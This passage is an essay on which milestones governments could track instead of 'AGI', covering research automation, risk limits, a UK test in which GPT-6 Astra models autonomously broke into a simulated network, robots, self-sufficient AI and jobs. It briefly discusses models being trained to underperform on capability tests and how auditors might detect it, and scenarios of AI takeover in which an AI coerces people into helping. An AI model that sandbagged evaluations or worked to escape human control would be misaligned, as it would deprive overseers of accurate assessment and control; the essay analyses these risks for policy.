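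Capability tests have a similar weakness, because a company could train its AI to do badly on them. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out a hidden ability, and by checking the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to fail.

A rule works better when the easiest way to satisfy it also serves its purpose. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to spend a share of their computing, perhaps 25%, on safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. A company that secretly used this share to make its models more capable would pay for all of the work and then have to publish most of it, giving its competitors the benefit. Comprehension audits also have some of this quality, because if staff prepared by having AI coach them on the code and the coaching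 worked, they would understand the code.

The AI Futures Project's preferred rule would limit the danger itself rather than rely on these substitutes. Several independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below, say, 1% a month. That limit is alarmingly high. If three companies each ran exactly that risk for a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 30%. The group argues that developing AI at full speed could be much worse, and that even staying below 1% might be extremely hard.

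A limit on risk would let a company continue its research when it had good evidence that the work was safe, and the company couldn't avoid the limit by relabelling tasks. But the risk estimate would depend entirely on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them to lower it, and a government could press them to raise it for a company it disliked. Limits on computing would apply equally to every frontier company, which is one reason the AI Futures Project would start with simpler rules and introduce limits on risk later.

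## What a research-automation threshold would miss

A government that tracked only the automation of AI research could miss a dangerous ability that arrived first. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the highest on OpenAI's scale. But the automated research "intern" that OpenAI announced three days later still needed people to decide what to work on.

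### Dangerous skills can come first

AI's capabilities are uneven, so it can master a task that is hard for people before one that is easy for them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) tested AI agents on parts of an Epoch researcher's own job. One task was to rebuild the web interface for an economic model with more than forty parameters, which would take a person several days. Another was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes a person about two tedious hours. The agents failed at both. The researcher expected AI to manage the interface by late 2027 but the article only by mid-2028, because one agent had struggled to copy and paste and another had made up the footnotes. The difficulty of the two tasks for people would have suggested the opposite order. Those agents date from February 2026, and newer models use computers far better.

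The clearest case of a dangerous skill appearing early comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of the institute's simulated attacks, a 32-step break-in on a small, weakly defended network. The institute reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research, follows many standard security practices and, unlike the earlier network, has no deliberately planted way in.

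GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts without human help, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never succeeded (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier tests.

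The conditions favoured the attackers, because the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, though it gave them no passwords. So the test doesn't show that Astra could avoid detection inside a real company.

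A research-automation threshold also can't show whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. In his 2025 debate with Ajeya Cotra, Arvind Narayanan said that a shift towards attackers in cybersecurity would help convince him that some level of capability was worth slowing down for. He wanted contests between automated attackers and automated defenders, like the Cyber Grand Challenge that the US defence research agency DARPA ran about a decade ago. Zero Energy had automated attackers but no automated defenders.

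Even so, organisations need to act on the result, however automated AI research is. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”，英国提醒企业*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to redo risk assessments from 2025 or earlier and to fix newly discovered flaws within hours. Models that anyone can download usually trail the best ones by four to six months, so the centre expects some of them to have similar abilities in 2027, and attackers could strip out their safeguards.

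Anyone waiting for full research automation would have had no reason to do any of this. In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research and did none of it with full autonomy. A measure of partial automation would have been more useful, since hacking and AI research both depend on programming. But it would have shown only that AI was getting better at technical work, which isn't enough information for a network administrator.

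Supporters of a research-automation threshold can reply that they never meant it as a list of dangers, and that separate tests should cover hacking. OpenAI's safety framework already works this way. Under it, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Because of that threshold, OpenAI encrypted Astra's files, monitored all its use of tools and initially restricted it even inside the company. Staff had to pause any work that didn't comply. OpenAI could do all this without deciding how much of its research AI had automated. This is a good reply, but it gives up on replacing AGI with a single milestone.

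### How soon would the missing skills follow?

AI researchers work mostly on computers, so AI could take over their jobs and still be unable to repair a pump or run a shop. The usual reply is that this gap would soon close, because millions of automated researchers would teach AI whatever skills it lacked.

This is fairly convincing for skills that AI can practise on a computer. Epoch's researcher notes that models' time horizons on tasks involving visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, but were growing at about the same rate, doubling roughly twice a year. Closing a gap of that size takes 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so computer use was about three years behind. If automated research doubled the rate of progress in both, the delay would fall to about a year and a half.

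Skills that AI can learn only inside real organisations could take longer. Narayanan thinks AI has to learn from unusual cases that come up in real work, and that people won't let it learn by trial and error where mistakes have serious consequences. He accepts that he would be wrong if training on games and simulations carried over well to open-ended tasks. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that AI can learn unfamiliar games quickly, but mistakes in these games don't carry the legal risks of mistakes in real work.

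Physical skills are the hardest case. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots for years, disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly their brains, in which case automated research would help a great deal. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Even a very intelligent robot isn't worth buying if it needs a new elbow motor every week.

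Lee's best evidence is Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that travels at four miles an hour. It already worked well when he saw it six years earlier, and he wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't think the hardware needed a major breakthrough, and he suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits held the robots back. Many more excellent AI researchers might have helped with the maintenance, but they couldn't have made customers willing to pay more for delivered food.

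The number of robots matters too. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year, which is in the range Cotra mentions, and none ever wears out. The table shows when the total would reach various sizes.

| Robots needed | If production doubles every year | If it quadruples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Year 7 | Year 5 |
| 100 million | Year 14 | Year 8 |
| 1 billion | Year 17 | Year 10 |

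Lee expects that going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots will take 10 to 20 years, which roughly matches the middle column. Cotra thinks AI might need only millions of robots, which even annual doubling would provide within a decade. Much of their disagreement about timing is therefore about how many robots AI needs. A research-automation threshold doesn't measure that, so it is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do physical work on a large scale.

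### Most of the economy isn't research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think people pay too much attention to research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they estimate that research and development accounted for about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. Productivity grew by about 1.9% a year, of which private research contributed 0.2 percentage points and public research roughly the same. About half of the growth came from capital, such as more and better machines for each worker. They conclude that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs.

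They also expect AI to automate ordinary jobs before research. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six needed abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only one did. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do all of these tasks, it will already have automated a large share of other work, and the public will have noticed.

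The first argument is about value, so it counts less against a milestone that people want mainly for warning. The historical 20% also reflects research by a limited number of people, and AI could enormously increase the number of researchers. Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology used only to automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, which could more than double American productivity growth.

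Erdil and Barnett's second argument works better for medicine than for AI, because AI researchers don't handle tissue samples. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, also suggests that research can speed up before AI has taken over most ordinary jobs. But Erdil and Barnett were writing about full automation, which hasn't happened. They also think a shortage of computing power would probably keep automated AI research from accelerating much on its own.

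AI can affect employment without fully automating any job. If it does half the work of ten bookkeepers and the firm has no more bookkeeping to do, the firm needs only five of them. Jobs may also change instead of disappearing. Epoch's researcher found that the best models had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, by February 2026, while AI's economic effects remained muted. One reason is that workers move to whatever AI can't yet do. If AI wrote better questions for Epoch's podcast than the staff did, the staff would concentrate on asking good follow-ups during the recording.

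A labour ministry would learn little about any of this from an index of automation at Anthropic, and not much more from GDPval. It needs figures on hiring, hours and wages in each occupation. Those figures arrive late and are affected by many things besides AI, but they measure what the ministry is responsible for.

### Whose concerns come first?

Research automation happens inside a few companies, and many of the people who want to track it worry mainly about an intelligence explosion or an AI takeover. Cotra, for example, writes on Planned Obsolescence that she is "professionally interested in whether AI systems could take over the world". A translator who is losing clients, or a hospital deciding whether to trust a diagnostic system, has more immediate questions. If officials organise their work on AI around a single research-automation threshold, they will probably wait longer for answers.

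Cotra fears that the effects of research automation could reach the public suddenly. If so, it is a public concern even though few people can see it happening. Narayanan doesn't share that fear, but he strongly supports making companies reveal how they use AI internally. People who disagree about the danger can therefore agree on collecting data about internal use, as long as officials collect other data too.

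Governments would also depend on the companies if they measured something else. The AI Security Institute designed its own hacking test, but ran it on a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI hadn't yet released and that lacked the cyber safeguards OpenAI applies to the public version.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra has proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone, which depends much less on what happens in a lab. AI is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would have to maintain its power stations and replace worn-out chips, which means running the mines and factories that supply them. It would also need to invent new technology as resources ran out.

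The milestone depends on how people use AI as well as on what it can do. A system that could run a power station wouldn't count if people still ran all the power stations. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to, and anyone who expects otherwise has a real disagreement with her about the future.

In January 2026 she thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

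Besides his doubts about robots, Lee points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by experiment. Lee's example is somewhat unfair to her, since the experts would still be around while companies automated their jobs. But he also doubts that replacing them would be very profitable, because chip factories have probably already automated most of their routine work.

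Cotra suggests that AI might also skip humanoid robots if very intelligent systems designed tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Their disagreement partly repeats the argument about an intelligence explosion, because it depends on how quickly AI far smarter than people could invent something radically new.

Self-sufficiency is useful for thinking about human extinction, since an AI that killed everyone while it still needed people to run its power stations would also destroy itself. But it would be a bad trigger for safety rules. Cotra says that AI might be able to take over while still depending on people for physical work, and that nobody should wait for self-sufficiency before acting. She also expects a period when nobody can tell whether the few remaining workers are essential.

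A better indicator for policy is the number of people AI depends on, which Cotra guesses is tens of millions today. Lee agrees that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots replaced them. But he doesn't think a few thousand people would be enough, because the jobs, such as working at a particular mine in Chile or connecting cables in a crawl space, are scattered around the world.

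The number of people an AI needs matters because one that needed only a few thousand might find enough volunteers or coerce people into helping. A government could use the count to decide which power stations and chip factories must keep human staff who can shut them down. Nobody has done this count yet. Cotra would start by mapping the whole supply chain and recording which steps people still do.

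### Adaptability, moral status and energy

Some of the milestones on Toner's list would help with other decisions. The milestone of AI as adaptable as people matters most for jobs. Workers have usually survived automation by learning to do something else, as the Epoch staff would by turning to follow-up questions. If AI could learn the new task as quickly and cheaply as they could, moving to it wouldn't protect them for long. Retraining would then be little help, so a government would need to think about how people without paid work would get an income.

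ARC-AGI-3 measures a small part of this ability. A better test would put AI and newly hired people in the same unfamiliar job for three months and compare how much they improved. This would show whether AI could learn on the job, one of the things Cotra said in January that agents still did worse than people. The test would be slow and expensive, and few employers would be willing to expose their customers to it.

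A research-automation threshold wouldn't show whether an AI has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. A mouse can probably suffer but can't do research, and an AI could automate all of AI research without having any experiences, or have experiences long before it was good at research. Moral status would affect whether a lab may delete a model or run a million copies of it through unpleasant tests. But there is no agreed way to determine whether an AI has it, so it can't work as a trigger. Labs and legislators will have to decide what precautions are worth taking while they remain unsure.

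Energy output has the opposite problem. In Toner's example, civilisation multiplies its energy output by ten every year, which means doubling it about every three and a half months. Nobody could miss or hide such a rise, but by then AI would already have transformed industry. A government could still settle who owned the new power stations and where their waste heat went, but it would be too late to decide whether to let the transformation begin.

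Other physical signs would appear earlier. Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how good the robots' hands are. Lee would also watch what the robots cost and how easy they are to repair. He would take rapid growth in robot production as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were mediocre, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs for clumsy hands.

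### Using several indicators

Each of these milestones suits a different decision, which is the main argument for tracking several of them.

| Decision | What to track | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to inspect or slow down AI companies | Research automation and the pace of progress | Mostly visible only inside the companies |
| When to strengthen networks or restrict a model | Success at hacking well-defended test networks | Good tests wear out quickly |
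| How to support workers | Hiring and wages, and how fast AI learns new jobs | Hiring and wages have many other causes |
| Which facilities must keep human staff | How many people AI depends on | Nobody has counted |
| How companies may treat AI systems | Evidence of consciousness | No agreed test |
| How to prepare for large-scale physical automation | Robot production, cost and reliability | Tells us little about AI that works only on computers |

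Tracking several indicators can also help settle disagreements that a single indicator can't. Narayanan suggests comparing whole views of the future with a collection of evidence, since precise yes-or-no questions tend to be too narrow. For example, if research automation rose quickly while robots barely improved, that would support Lee's view. If robots improved soon afterwards, Cotra's view would look better. An observer who tracked only research couldn't tell these two futures apart.

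But more indicators produce more false alarms. Suppose a government tracks five, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly signalling an emergency in any year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41% a year, and officials would soon learn to ignore the alarms. The government could wait until three indicators agreed, but then it would have missed Zero Energy, where a single test gave the warning. Tying each indicator to its own response is safer, because a false alarm about hacking would then lead to unnecessary security work rather than a halt in AI research.

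The bigger problem is that people would lose a shared reference point. For all its faults, "AGI" let researchers, investors and ministers ask one another the same question. A busy minister can ask when AGI will arrive but doesn't have time to absorb six trends with different weaknesses. If there were several indicators, companies could advertise whichever made them look best, and campaigners could choose the most alarming one. Toner thinks the different meanings of AGI are already damaging people's ability to think together about advanced AI, so some of this loss has already happened. People using several indicators might agree on what each one showed, but they would still have to argue about which mattered most.
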